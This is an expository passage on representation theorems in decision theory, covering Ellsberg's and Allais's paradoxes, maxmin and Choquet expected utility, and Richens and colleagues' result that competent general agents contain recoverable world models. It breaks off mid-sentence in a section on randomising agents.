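| Halpern and Piermont | A ranking of all conditional interventions | Equations, where the agent cares about the result | Probabilities of contexts |
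| Schenone | A ranking of bets after every intervention | All the arrows, and probabilities if money has a constant utility | Equations |
| Ellis and Thysen | Frequencies of choice, and the records the agent learns from | Minimal chains from action to outcome, and utilities | Arrows outside those chains |

Schenone's agent can reveal beliefs about effects that would otherwise not matter to her. The person in the dark room didn't care whether the lamp was dim or bright, but she would care if the observer offered to pay her £10 if it was bright.

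However, probabilities contain less information than equations. If someone would have a 0.6 chance of high earnings if forced to get a degree and a 0.4 chance if denied one, a degree might help one person in five and harm nobody, or it might help three in five and harm the other two. An equation that included each person's circumstances would distinguish these cases, but bets on earnings after an intervention don't.

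Yotam Alexander and Itzhak Gilboa define causality by simplicity of description instead. Roughly, one thing causes another if mentioning it allows a shorter description of what has been observed. This definition requires no interventions, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so two people with the same data could find different causes.

### Whether an action is an intervention

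Schenone's theorem and Halpern and Piermont's both treat the agent's options as interventions, but real actions often disturb other mechanisms as well. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) imagine a novelist who has data on the genre and sales of many books and on the average sales of each author's earlier books. According to her causal model, setting the genre to romance would increase her sales. But "genre" in the data is the bookseller's classification of a finished book, whereas her option is to try to write a romance, which may turn out badly if she has written only science fiction.

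She would be justified in treating her choice as an intervention if she could assume that sales depend on genre and past sales in the same way for her next book as for the books in the data, whatever she does. Johnston and colleagues think this assumption is usually unreasonable, because it implies that a large enough set of observations is as good as an experiment. They prefer to assume what they call precedent, which means that everything she could do, in any circumstances she might be in, has been done before, and the results are somewhere in the data, even if she can't tell which books they belong to. Given precedent, she may treat her choice as an intervention if the data also show a suitable conditional independence and the mechanisms that produce the data are not so finely adjusted to one another that this independence is a coincidence.

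An agent can also doubt whether her past actions were interventions, and a version of Ellis and Thysen's theorem allows for this. Tangles, like plaque, are a brain feature associated with Alzheimer's. Suppose treatment a nearly always prevents plaque, treatment b nearly always leaves it, and equal numbers of patients received each. Three quarters of the patients who received a had no tangles, compared with one quarter of those who received b.

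| Probability of staying healthy | No tangles | Tangles |
|---|---|---|
| No plaque (treatment a) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plaque (treatment b) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A doctor who thinks the treatments affect tangles predicts 0.75 · 0.6 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b, so she prefers a. A doctor who thinks tangles influenced who received which treatment believes a patient has an even chance of having no tangles under either treatment. She predicts 0.4 for a and 0.5 for b, so she prefers b. Their choices reveal which of them regards the past treatments as interventions.

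Even a genuine intervention can be correlated with things it doesn't affect. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that this can happen if the agent has "exotic evidence" about later events. If a doctor somehow already knew that a patient would recover, her choice of the weaker drug would be evidence that he had been robust to begin with, just as poverty is evidence of talent among students.

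The observer is worse off if he and the agent understand an option differently. Suppose he offers the central bank the option "raise the rate" and reads it as do[rate ← 1]. The bank would raise the rate by announcing it, and it believes that an unexpected rise reassures firms about the economy, so they keep hiring. When growth and the prior rate are both low, the bank is therefore indifferent between raising the rate and raising it while also keeping employment high. The observer concludes that the bank believes a high rate would not reduce employment in this situation. But the bank believes that a high rate by itself does reduce employment, and that the announcement would prevent this.

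The bank's preferences can satisfy every axiom. They can satisfy centeredness because an announcement that repeats the present rate reassures nobody. The bank's whole ranking also fits an equation in which employment depends on the prior rate as well. The observer therefore infers a unique causal model that the bank doesn't believe. Schenone's observer could make the same mistake if Alex assumed that forcing a degree on Mr Kane meant lowering the standard of the degree.

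The observer can't solve this by deciding afterwards which actions were interventions. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give an example with two researchers, Sofia and Omar. Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar tries other actions until one leaves the distribution of A unchanged, and Sofia declares her prediction confirmed. But she would have rejected any action that changed the distribution of A, so her prediction would have come true even if B caused A.

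Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that meets four attractive conditions is circular in this sense. Under a circular reading, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the original observations. They suggest that successful science avoids this by restricting in advance, often tacitly, which actions count as a given intervention. In the central bank example, the observer could specify a rise in the rate without any announcement. He would still need to know that the bank understood the option this way, which he can't learn from its ranking.

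## Choices that break the axioms: Ellsberg's urn and weaker theorems

Most of the theorems so far require the agent to obey Savage's sure-thing principle (P2), or an axiom that implies it. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people violate the principle and stand by doing so. Later theorems weaken the axioms to cover such people, and some of these theorems no longer assign a single probability to each event.

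### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before someone draws a ball, the agent chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. They knew that bet 1 had a 1/3 chance of winning and bet 4 had a 2/3 chance, while the chances for bets 2 and 3 depended on how many balls were black.

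Suppose some probability P represents these preferences. If the agent prefers bet 1 to bet 2, then P(red) > P(black). If she prefers bet 4 to bet 3, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). No probability satisfies both conditions. The two opposite choices, which the minority made, lead to the same contradiction.

These choices violate postulate P2. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 are the same two bets with $100 on yellow instead. Under P2, that change can't affect which one she prefers.

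Letting utilities vary with the state doesn't explain her choices. Let v(red), v(black) and v(yellow) be the probability of each colour multiplied by her utility of winning $100 if that colour is drawn. Her choices would still require both v(red) > v(black) and v(black) > v(red). No set of probabilities fits these choices, unlike Mr Smith's bets, which fitted more than one.

Savage had presented his postulates as maxims that people would want to follow on reflection, so Ellsberg asked colleagues at seminars about hypothetical bets and let them reconsider their answers, to rule out careless mistakes. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed the postulates. Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him.

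Raiffa argued that the agent should revise her preferences to fit the axioms. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet she gets. Plan K gives her bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails, and plan L gives her bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. With the usual preferences, she likes K's bet better however the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer K. But both plans win with a chance of exactly 1/2 whatever colour the ball is. If it is black, for example, K wins on tails and L wins on heads. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. That seems right, since the coin removes the uncertainty she objected to, but she must then deny that one plan is better than another whenever it gives her a better bet however the coin lands.

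### Allais's lotteries

Maurice Allais had published a different challenge in 1953. In a common version of it, the agent draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D's prize is larger. These preferences also violate P2, since A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, a and 1. Preferring A to B requires a > 0.1 + 0.89a, so 0.11a > 0.1. Preferring D to C requires the opposite, 0.11a < 0.1.

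In this case the contradiction concerns utility. Everybody agrees that each ticket has a 1/100 chance, and a person can be certain of that while making both choices. Her choices show that she doesn't rank options by their average utility, but they aren't evidence that her beliefs are imprecise.

### How many people choose this way

Laboratory studies in the 1960s and 1970s found that both patterns were systematic. According to Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, researchers have since used Ellsberg's basic design in hundreds of experiments, partly because it is easy to run. They add that people's attitudes to unknown odds depend on how likely the event is and on whether they stand to gain or lose, and that people sometimes prefer unknown odds to known ones.

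How often people avoid unknown odds also depends on the experiment's design. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2013) let subjects choose which events to bet on. A large majority were neutral between known and unknown odds, many others chose incoherently, and only a few consistently avoided or sought the unknown odds. Letting people pick the winning event removes their reason to suspect that the experimenter has filled the unknown urn against them. That suspicion may explain some of the aversion in other experiments.

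*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports a much higher figure from a harder test, with real payments and a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans. They could bet that two independent draws from an urn would match in colour. If the urn is known to be half red, the chance of winning is 1/2. If its share of red is an unknown p, the chance is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2 and is 5/9 if p is 1/3. Yet 55 per cent preferred the known urn, and the experimenters found that misunderstanding was not the main reason. The result shows that many people will accept worse odds to avoid unknown ones, though it doesn't measure how many would make Ellsberg's original choices.

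### Gilboa and Schmeidler: the worst of several probabilities

An agent who makes Ellsberg's choices may be indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow. Anscombe and Aumann's independence axiom then requires her to be indifferent between either bet and an equal mixture of the two. But the mixture hedges one bet against the other. It wins with a chance of 1/2 if the ball is black or yellow, and so with a chance of 1/3 overall, whatever the proportion of black to yellow balls. Since she likes known odds, she should prefer the mixture.

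Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), allow for this. They keep Anscombe and Aumann's other axioms and replace independence with two conditions:

1. Certainty-independence. For any α strictly between 0 and 1 and any constant act h, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h.
2. Uncertainty aversion. If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f.

A constant act here gives the same lottery in every state, so mixing it into a bet can't hedge anything. An agent satisfies the axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a set C of probabilities such that she ranks each act f by

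min Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), the lowest expected utility for any P in C.

The set is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every average of its members. It is unique, and u is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

To apply this to the urn, let $100 have a utility of 1 and let λ be the probability of black, so the probability of yellow is 2/3 − λ.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest if λ is from 0 to 2/3 | Lowest if λ is from 1/4 to 5/12 |
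|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | λ | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 − λ | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In both columns she prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, because she judges bet 2 as if there were few black balls and bet 3 as if there were many. Any range that extends both below and above 1/3 gives the same choices, so the observer needs more comparisons to find her range. If she is indifferent between bet 2 and a lottery that wins with probability 1/4, the lower end is 1/4. If she is indifferent between bet 3 and a lottery that wins with probability 7/12, the upper end is 1 − 7/12 = 5/12.

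The set need not contain every composition she knows to be possible. If it did, bet 2 would be worth nothing to her.

The proof first defines each act's value as the utility of the constant act that the agent finds equally good. Certainty-independence implies that raising an act's utility by the same amount in every state raises its value by that amount. Uncertainty aversion implies that adding two acts' utilities state by state gives an act whose value is at least the sum of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler then show that for each act there is a probability under which that act's expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least its own value. C is built from these probabilities, so each act's lowest expected utility over C is its value.

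Ozdenoren and his co-authors later derived the same rule for Savage's acts, without lotteries. Blume, Easley and Halpern's undecided investor also has a set of probabilities, but she has no preference between two options when the probabilities disagree about which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent always has a preference, because she judges each option by the probability in her set that gives it the lowest expected utility.

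### Schmeidler: degrees that don't add up

In another theorem, published in the same year, Schmeidler gave the agent one number for each event instead of a set of probabilities. The number v(E) is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls when an event is enlarged. But the numbers for separate events need not add up. In the urn, they might be

v(red) = 1/3, v(black) = v(yellow) = 1/4, v(black or yellow) = 2/3.

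An act's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus, for each step up to a better outcome, the increase in utility times v of the event that the act gives at least that outcome. If an act pays $100 on black, $40 on yellow and nothing on red, and utility is proportional to money with $100 worth 1, its value is 0.4 · v(black or yellow) + 0.6 · v(black) = 0.4 · 2/3 + 0.6 · 1/4 ≈ 0.417. Schmeidler's axiom requires independence only among acts that never rank two states in opposite orders. Bets on black and on yellow rank those two states in opposite orders, so the agent may gain by mixing the bets.

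Calling v a degree of belief is awkward because the agent knows that two thirds of the balls are black or yellow, yet her values of v for black and yellow add up to only 1/2. The missing 1/6 could mean that she hasn't decided how to divide the two thirds between the colors, or that she has divided it equally but discounts each half because she distrusts the division.

Schmeidler had shown that his rule agrees with the maxmin rule whenever v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F) for all events E and F. The maxmin rule then uses the set of all probabilities that give each event E at least v(E), which in this example means every λ from 1/4 to 5/12. Schmeidler's theorem also covers people who seek unknown odds, for whom v(black) and v(yellow) might each be 0.4.

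### Machina and Schmeidler: probability without expected utility

In 1992 Mark Machina and Schmeidler showed that an observer can recover a single probability from someone who makes Allais's choices. They dropped P2 and strengthened P4, the postulate that an agent's bets reveal the same beliefs whatever the prize. Suppose events E and F don't overlap, and the agent prefers getting the better of two prizes on E and the worse on F to the reverse. The stronger P4 requires her to keep that preference when the two prizes change and when the outcomes outside E and F change.

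Such an agent has a unique probability function and judges an act only by how likely it makes each outcome. She prefers to make better outcomes more likely, but she need not maximize expected utility. Machina and Schmeidler call her probabilistically sophisticated.

For example, suppose she values an option as Schmeidler's agent does, with v(E) = P(E)² for every event, and her utility is 0.6 for $1 million and 1 for $5 million.

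| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| A | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 · 0.99² + 0.4 · 0.1² ≈ 0.592 |
| C | 0.6 · 0.11² ≈ 0.007 |
| D | 1 · 0.1² = 0.01 |

She makes both of Allais's choices while giving each ticket a probability of 1/100. Ellsberg's choices, however, violate the strengthened P4. Someone who makes these choices prefers bet 1 to bet 2, so she would rather have the $100 on red than on black, but her preference reverses when the outcome on yellow changes. We therefore cannot use Machina and Schmeidler's theorem to attribute beliefs to her.

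The same agent shows how much the attributed belief depends on the theorem. For a coin she knows is fair, v is 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, and her bets on it also fit a maxmin rule in which the probability of heads ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. An observer who assumed the maxmin rule would mistake her attitude to risk for imprecise belief. He could correct the mistake if he knew that she knew the odds, but he couldn't learn that from her ranking of the bets.

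Some people make both Allais's choices and Ellsberg's. *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2012) extends the idea of hedging to lotteries with known odds and shows that one axiom can then account for both.

### Imprecise belief or caution

Ellsberg explained these choices by saying that people act cautiously "without actually expecting the worst". In his 1961 rule, the agent has a best estimate of the probabilities. She gives weight ρ to the expected utility under this estimate and weight 1 − ρ to the lowest expected utility under any probabilities she considers reasonable, where ρ measures her confidence in the estimate. If she estimates that each colour has probability 1/3, considers every composition of the urn reasonable, and has ρ = 3/4, then bet 2 is worth 3/4 · 1/3 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/4 to her.

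The maxmin agent whose range is 1/4 to 5/12 also gives it this value. The table compares her with two agents who follow Ellsberg's rule.

| Best estimate of black | Weight on the estimate | Range she considers | Value of bet 2 | Value of bet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/4 to 5/12 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 to 1/2 | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/4 | 7/12 |

The three agents also agree about every other act on the urn. Giving weight to the estimate has the same effect as moving every probability in the range part of the way towards it, and in each row the result is the range from 1/4 to 5/12. So we can't tell from choices among these acts whether someone has an imprecise belief about black, or a precise one that she is reluctant to rely on. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set is unique only if we assume that she follows the maxmin rule, much as Savage's probability is unique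 only if we assume that utility is the same in every state.

William Fellner, who published a similar experiment alongside Ellsberg's paper, preferred the second reading, that people had genuine probabilities but "slanted" them when they decided. Ellsberg objected in his 1962 doctoral thesis that intervals of probability described the phenomenon better. By then he favoured theories that start from a person's own judgements of likelihood, because they made vague beliefs easier to discuss than a theory that admits only preferences.

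Choices can still rule out some combinations of a belief and a decision rule. In the two-ball experiment, a bet on the unknown urn has at least a 1/2 chance of winning, whatever the urn's composition. A maxmin agent who thinks the draws are independent can't value the bet below 1/2, however imprecise her belief about the composition, and neither can someone who follows Ellsberg's rule. The 55 per cent who preferred the known urn may have had imprecise beliefs, but that imprecision doesn't explain their choice. The experimenters conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake rather than because it might bring a worse outcome.

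*Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments* describes an attempt to measure separately how ambiguous each investor finds each asset and how much she dislikes ambiguity. In a survey with real payments, investors made choices about a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. The estimated dislike of ambiguity was highly correlated across assets, which is some evidence that it is a stable trait. But to separate the two, researchers have to assume how they combine to produce choices, and the table shows that different assumptions can fit the same choices.

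### Elliott: frequently irrational agents

Ellsberg's colleagues understood probability well, but other people violate the axioms because they miss logical connections or lose track of complicated options. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, gives a theorem for these people that concerns only gambles with two outcomes. Elliott assumes that a person maximises expected utility on these gambles and neither seeks nor avoids risk, though she may choose badly among more complicated options. Allais's problem can't arise among these gambles, because its option B has three outcomes.

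The observer measures utilities and then beliefs, much as Ramsey did, and infers how strongly the agent believes P from where she ranks a gamble on P between its two prizes. Elliott replaces Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions with a requirement that the agent believe each prize implies the condition for winning it. For example, the prize if it rains could be "I have an umbrella and it rains".

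If her preferences satisfy his axioms, her degrees of belief are unique, and her utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation. But her degrees of belief need not form a probability function. Her degrees of belief in P and not-P must add up to 1, and she must believe propositions she considers equivalent to the same degree. There are almost no other constraints. In one of Elliott's examples, an agent believes P to degree 0.75 and "P or Q" to degree 0.25. The observer has to specify in advance which propositions she has beliefs about, since the theorem doesn't derive this from her preferences.

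Elliott thinks one of his axioms is especially implausible for ordinary people. It requires every gamble on P to give the same degree of belief in P, whatever the prizes. Without it, the observer gets an interval instead of a single number. Suppose the agent values one gamble on P halfway between its prizes and another a quarter of the way up from the worse prize to the better. The interval is then from 1/4 to 1/2. A third gamble valued a third of the way up wouldn't change the interval, but one valued a fifth of the way up would extend it down to 1/5. Elliott takes the interval as a limit on what the agent's degree of belief could be. She may have a precise degree of belief inside the interval and apply it inconsistently.

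He also considers dropping the requirement that each gamble be exactly as good as some outcome or some gamble on an even chance. The observer can then only place the gamble between others, and again gets an interval. If the agent can't compare some outcomes, her utilities become imprecise too, and the limits on her beliefs become even looser. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) offers another theorem for partly irrational agents. Its assumptions about rationality are weak and don't include maximising expected utility.

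Elliott's main theorem excludes Ellsberg's choices because it requires belief in a proposition and belief in its negation to add up to 1, so preferring bet 4 to bet 3 still implies that black is more likely than red. But if we drop the axiom about prizes and consider only gambles on the three colours and on fair coins, the maxmin agent fits. Bet 2 puts her degree of belief in black at 1/4, and bet 3 puts it at 1 − 7/12 = 5/12, so Elliott's interval is exactly Gilboa and Schmeidler's range. He would read the interval as a limit on her belief, while in their theorem the whole range is the representation.

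This agreement breaks down in Ellsberg's other example, which has two urns of 100 balls each. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains red and black in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. They are also indifferent between betting on red and black from the second urn, so Elliott's method classifies "red from the second urn" as a proposition they think as likely as not. Another of his axioms then requires them to value a bet on it as highly as a bet on red from the first urn, but they value it less. Elliott acknowledges that he would have to revise the theorem "at a very fundamental level" if ordinary people with imprecise beliefs follow something like the maxmin rule.

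## From competence to a world model: Richens and colleagues' theorem

The theorems so far derive beliefs from axioms about preference. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replace the axioms with an assumption about performance. They prove that if an agent can achieve enough different goals, one can work out from its choices, to within a known error, how its environment responds to its actions.

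The theorem bears on an old dispute in artificial intelligence about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. Engineers have since built many capable "model-free" systems, which learn what to do without a separate component that predicts consequences. Richens and colleagues asked whether such a system could become general without learning to predict. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had already claimed in 1970 to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that the regulator follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

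### Environment, goals and failure rate

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A state here is the present situation, which the agent can see, whereas in Savage's theorem a state is something the agent is uncertain about. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is an estimate of all the probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

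The simplest goal is to reach one of a given set of states, perhaps while taking a given action, either now, at the next time step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, which the agent must complete in order. An either-or goal offers several sequences, and the agent needs to complete only one. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by achieving ten simple goals in order or find an engineer and then alert her, which is a goal of depth 10.

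An agent is a policy, meaning a rule that selects an action for each goal and each history so far. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed with probability at least 0.72. A low success rate doesn't count against the agent if no policy could do better.

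### How an either-or goal measures a probability

Suppose the machine keeps stalling, and pressing "restart" gets it running with probability p. The observer wants to find p from the robot's policy. He gives it this goal:

- either turn left now, and then have at most k of the next m restarts work,
- or turn right now, and then have more than k of them work.

Turning left or right doesn't affect the machine, and the robot can always return to it. The first move only determines which of the two results will count as success, much as a bet does. Let p be 0.7 and m be 10.

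| k | Chance that at most k restarts work | Chance that more than k work | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The best policy switches from right to left at k = 7, the median number of successes. The observer divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. He needs only the robot's first move for each k, so he never has to watch a restart.

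The method is close to Savage's, in which John compared the egg with longer and longer lists of coin sequences. Here, repetitions of the uncertain event replace the coin. The observer doesn't need to measure utilities, because he has told the robot what counts as success.

The observer's estimate can be less exact if the robot sometimes fails. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to switch at k = 7, because turning left at k = 6 would give it only 0.35 instead of 0.65, and turning right at k = 7 would be nearly as bad. With δ = 0.5, it could turn either way at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

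### The error bound

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the stalled machine and press "restart" and one for the result. The first move adds another, so m attempts need a depth of n = 2m + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses a standard inequality about how far a random quantity can stray from its average. The number of successes has an average of mp and a standard deviation of √(mp(1 − p)). An agent with failure rate δ can't switch further from mp than this standard deviation divided by √(1 − δ). Dividing by m gives the bound. For p = 0.5, it has these values:

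| Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An estimate between 0 and 1 can't be more than 0.5 away from a true value of 0.5, so any bound above 0.5 is uninformative. At a depth of 101, which allows 50 attempts, the bound for δ = 0.1 is already informative. The last column shows that even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could reveals the probability to within 0.07, provided that it maintains this standard for goals of depth 1,001. When an agent is nearly optimal, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

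The bound is much weaker for rare events. With 50 attempts, any event with a probability below about 1.4 per cent will probably not happen, so the best policy bets on "at most 0" and the observer estimates the probability as zero. He can't distinguish a breakdown that happens once in a hundred restarts from one that happens once in a million. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with a limited horizon need not have learned such probabilities.

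Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to a general agent, since any training that produces one must also teach it how its environment works. In this sense, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. They also suggest extracting the model from a capable system and using it to check whether the system's plans are safe.

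The argument depends on which goals an agent must master to count as general. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but they are odd. A robot could be excellent at repairing machines and finding engineers without being able to judge whether more than 23 of the next 50 restarts will work. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also be enough, which would make the result apply more widely.

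Richens and colleagues also use "contain" in a narrow sense in their title, to mean that someone who had the agent's whole policy could calculate the probabilities from it. It doesn't follow that the agent uses a model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

### Goals for the next step only

The theorem gives no useful bound at a depth of 1. To find out whether this is a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state and has no ability beyond that. They proved that any given transition probability could have any value from 0 to 1 and still be compatible with the agent's policy.

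Suppose the robot's goal is for the machine to be running at the next step, and it presses "restart" rather than waiting. The observer learns that restarting is at least as likely to work as waiting, but both chances could be 0.9 or both could be 0.01. In the proof, all actions have the same effects, so any action the agent takes is optimal.

The policy still shows which action makes a given result at least as likely as any other action would. But unlike the either-or goals, it provides no comparison between two results of the same action. Richens and colleagues add that representation theorems usually deal with this short-sighted case. Savage's observer can nevertheless find probabilities from single choices, because he can attach prizes to any events he likes. The opening move in an either-or goal is similar to choosing between such bets.

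### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

They used simpler either-or goals than those in the proof, with a choice between a number of successes in a row and a number of failures in a row. If restarts work with probability 0.7, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.028, of two failures 0.09, and of three failures 0.027. An optimal robot therefore prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures. The observer takes the midpoint between two and three failures, solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^2.5, and estimates p at 0.72.

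The table gives the average error over all transitions.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

With more experience, the agents could handle deeper goals. For each agent, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth at which its failure rate averaged no more than 4 per cent. The error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. Every agent failed some goals entirely, so its worst failure rate was 1. The theorem therefore gave no guarantee for these agents, but in practice a low average failure rate was enough to recover the model.

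The experiment is less relevant to the dispute about model-free systems, because the agents weren't model-free. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to calculate the best policy for each goal. The method therefore recovered models that the experimenters had built into the agents. The errors in each row probably level off because deeper goals bring the observer closer to the agent's own estimates but can't correct them.

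### Known goals and true probabilities

Planning takes a goal and a world model and calculates a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and calculates the goal. Richens and colleagues take a policy and its goals and calculate the world model. Savage had only the agent's preferences and had to find both its goals and its world model.

| | Savage | Halpern and Piermont | Richens and colleagues |
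|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | inferred | inferred | given |
| What the observer needs | a ranking of all acts | a ranking of all conditional interventions | the first action for each either-or goal |
| Main assumption | consistent preferences | consistent preferences | success in the real environment |
| What he recovers | the agent's probabilities | the agent's equations | the true transition probabilities |

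The probability that Savage's observer recovers may be badly wrong. A walker who is certain it will rain in the Sahara tomorrow can satisfy all seven postulates. Richens and colleagues' agent can't be that wrong about the events in its goals, because it would then fail at those goals too often.

Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its actions at random. An observer may be able to find a probability function and a utility function that fit its behaviour, but the agent can act at random without learning anything about the world. So the existence of a representation doesn't show that the agent has learned a world model.

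This is weaker than it looks as an objection to Savage's theorem itself. If the observer reads random behaviour as indifference between all the options, the agent violates P5, which requires it to prefer something to something else. Every probability assignment then fits the agent's choices, so the observer can't use the theorem to attribute any particular belief to it. If the observer instead reads each choice as a strict preference, cycles soon appear. With three options and a coin toss for each pair, the chance of a cycle is already 1/4. But the wider point holds, because no axiom on preferences alone can guarantee that the agent's probabilities have anything to do with its environment. Whether those probabilities are even the agent's beliefs is a separate dispute.

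Competence is easier to measure than consistency over trillions of hypothetical acts, and Richens and colleagues present this as an advantage. However, an observer who tests the robot on their either-or goals will see it press "restart" many times, so he could estimate p by counting how often the machine starts. Extracting p from the policy saves him work only if he has another reason to believe the robot is competent at these goals, such as its success with different ones.

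Transition probabilities also contain less causal information than Halpern and Piermont's equations. A central bank might know how likely each combination of inflation and employment is after it raises the interest rate, and achieve its goals as often as possible, without knowing whether inflation affects employment or the reverse. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to changes in its environment. Together, the two results imply that adapting to a new environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

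### Recovering the agent's own model

Richens and colleagues adapt the theorem to recover what the agent believes, instead of what is true, by measuring success with the agent's own world model M. They assume that, according to M, the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The same proof then recovers M to within the same error, even if M is false. If the robot's model gives a restart a probability of 0.4 when the true probability is 0.7, the observer recovers a value close to 0.4.

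Richens and colleagues think this version may be attractive as a representation theorem. It doesn't require the agent to rank every option, since a policy shows only the action the agent takes, and it allows for mistakes in planning. But it assumes that the agent has a world model and acts closely in line with it. In this respect it is closer to Ramsey's procedure than to Savage's.

It also assumes that the agent wants to achieve the goal and doesn't care how. Suppose that, unknown to the observer, the robot values success after turning right twice as much as success after turning left. With p = 0.7 and ten attempts, it switches at k = 8, and the observer's estimate is 0.8. With a thousand attempts, it switches at about 706, and the estimate is 0.706. The bias nearly disappears because the factor of two applies only once, while each further attempt makes the two results easier to tell apart.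 The theorem covers this robot, since the robot never accepts less than half the best available chance of success.

A preference that grows with the number of attempts is more damaging. If each successful restart doubled the value of achieving the goal, the robot would behave exactly as if p were 0.82, no matter how many attempts the observer used. This is the rescaling argument again, and only the assumption that the goals are known rules it out.

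### Randomising agents and hidden states

The theorem requires the agent to follow a deterministic policy and see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions.

If the robot chooses its first move at random, the observer looks for the k at which turning left becomes more likely than turning right. The failure rate must now be below 1/2. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between left and right, and then pursued that option as well as possible, would succeed half the time. That is at least half the best possible chance, so its failure rate would be no more than 1/2, but its first moves would reveal nothing about p. With m attempts, the new bound is

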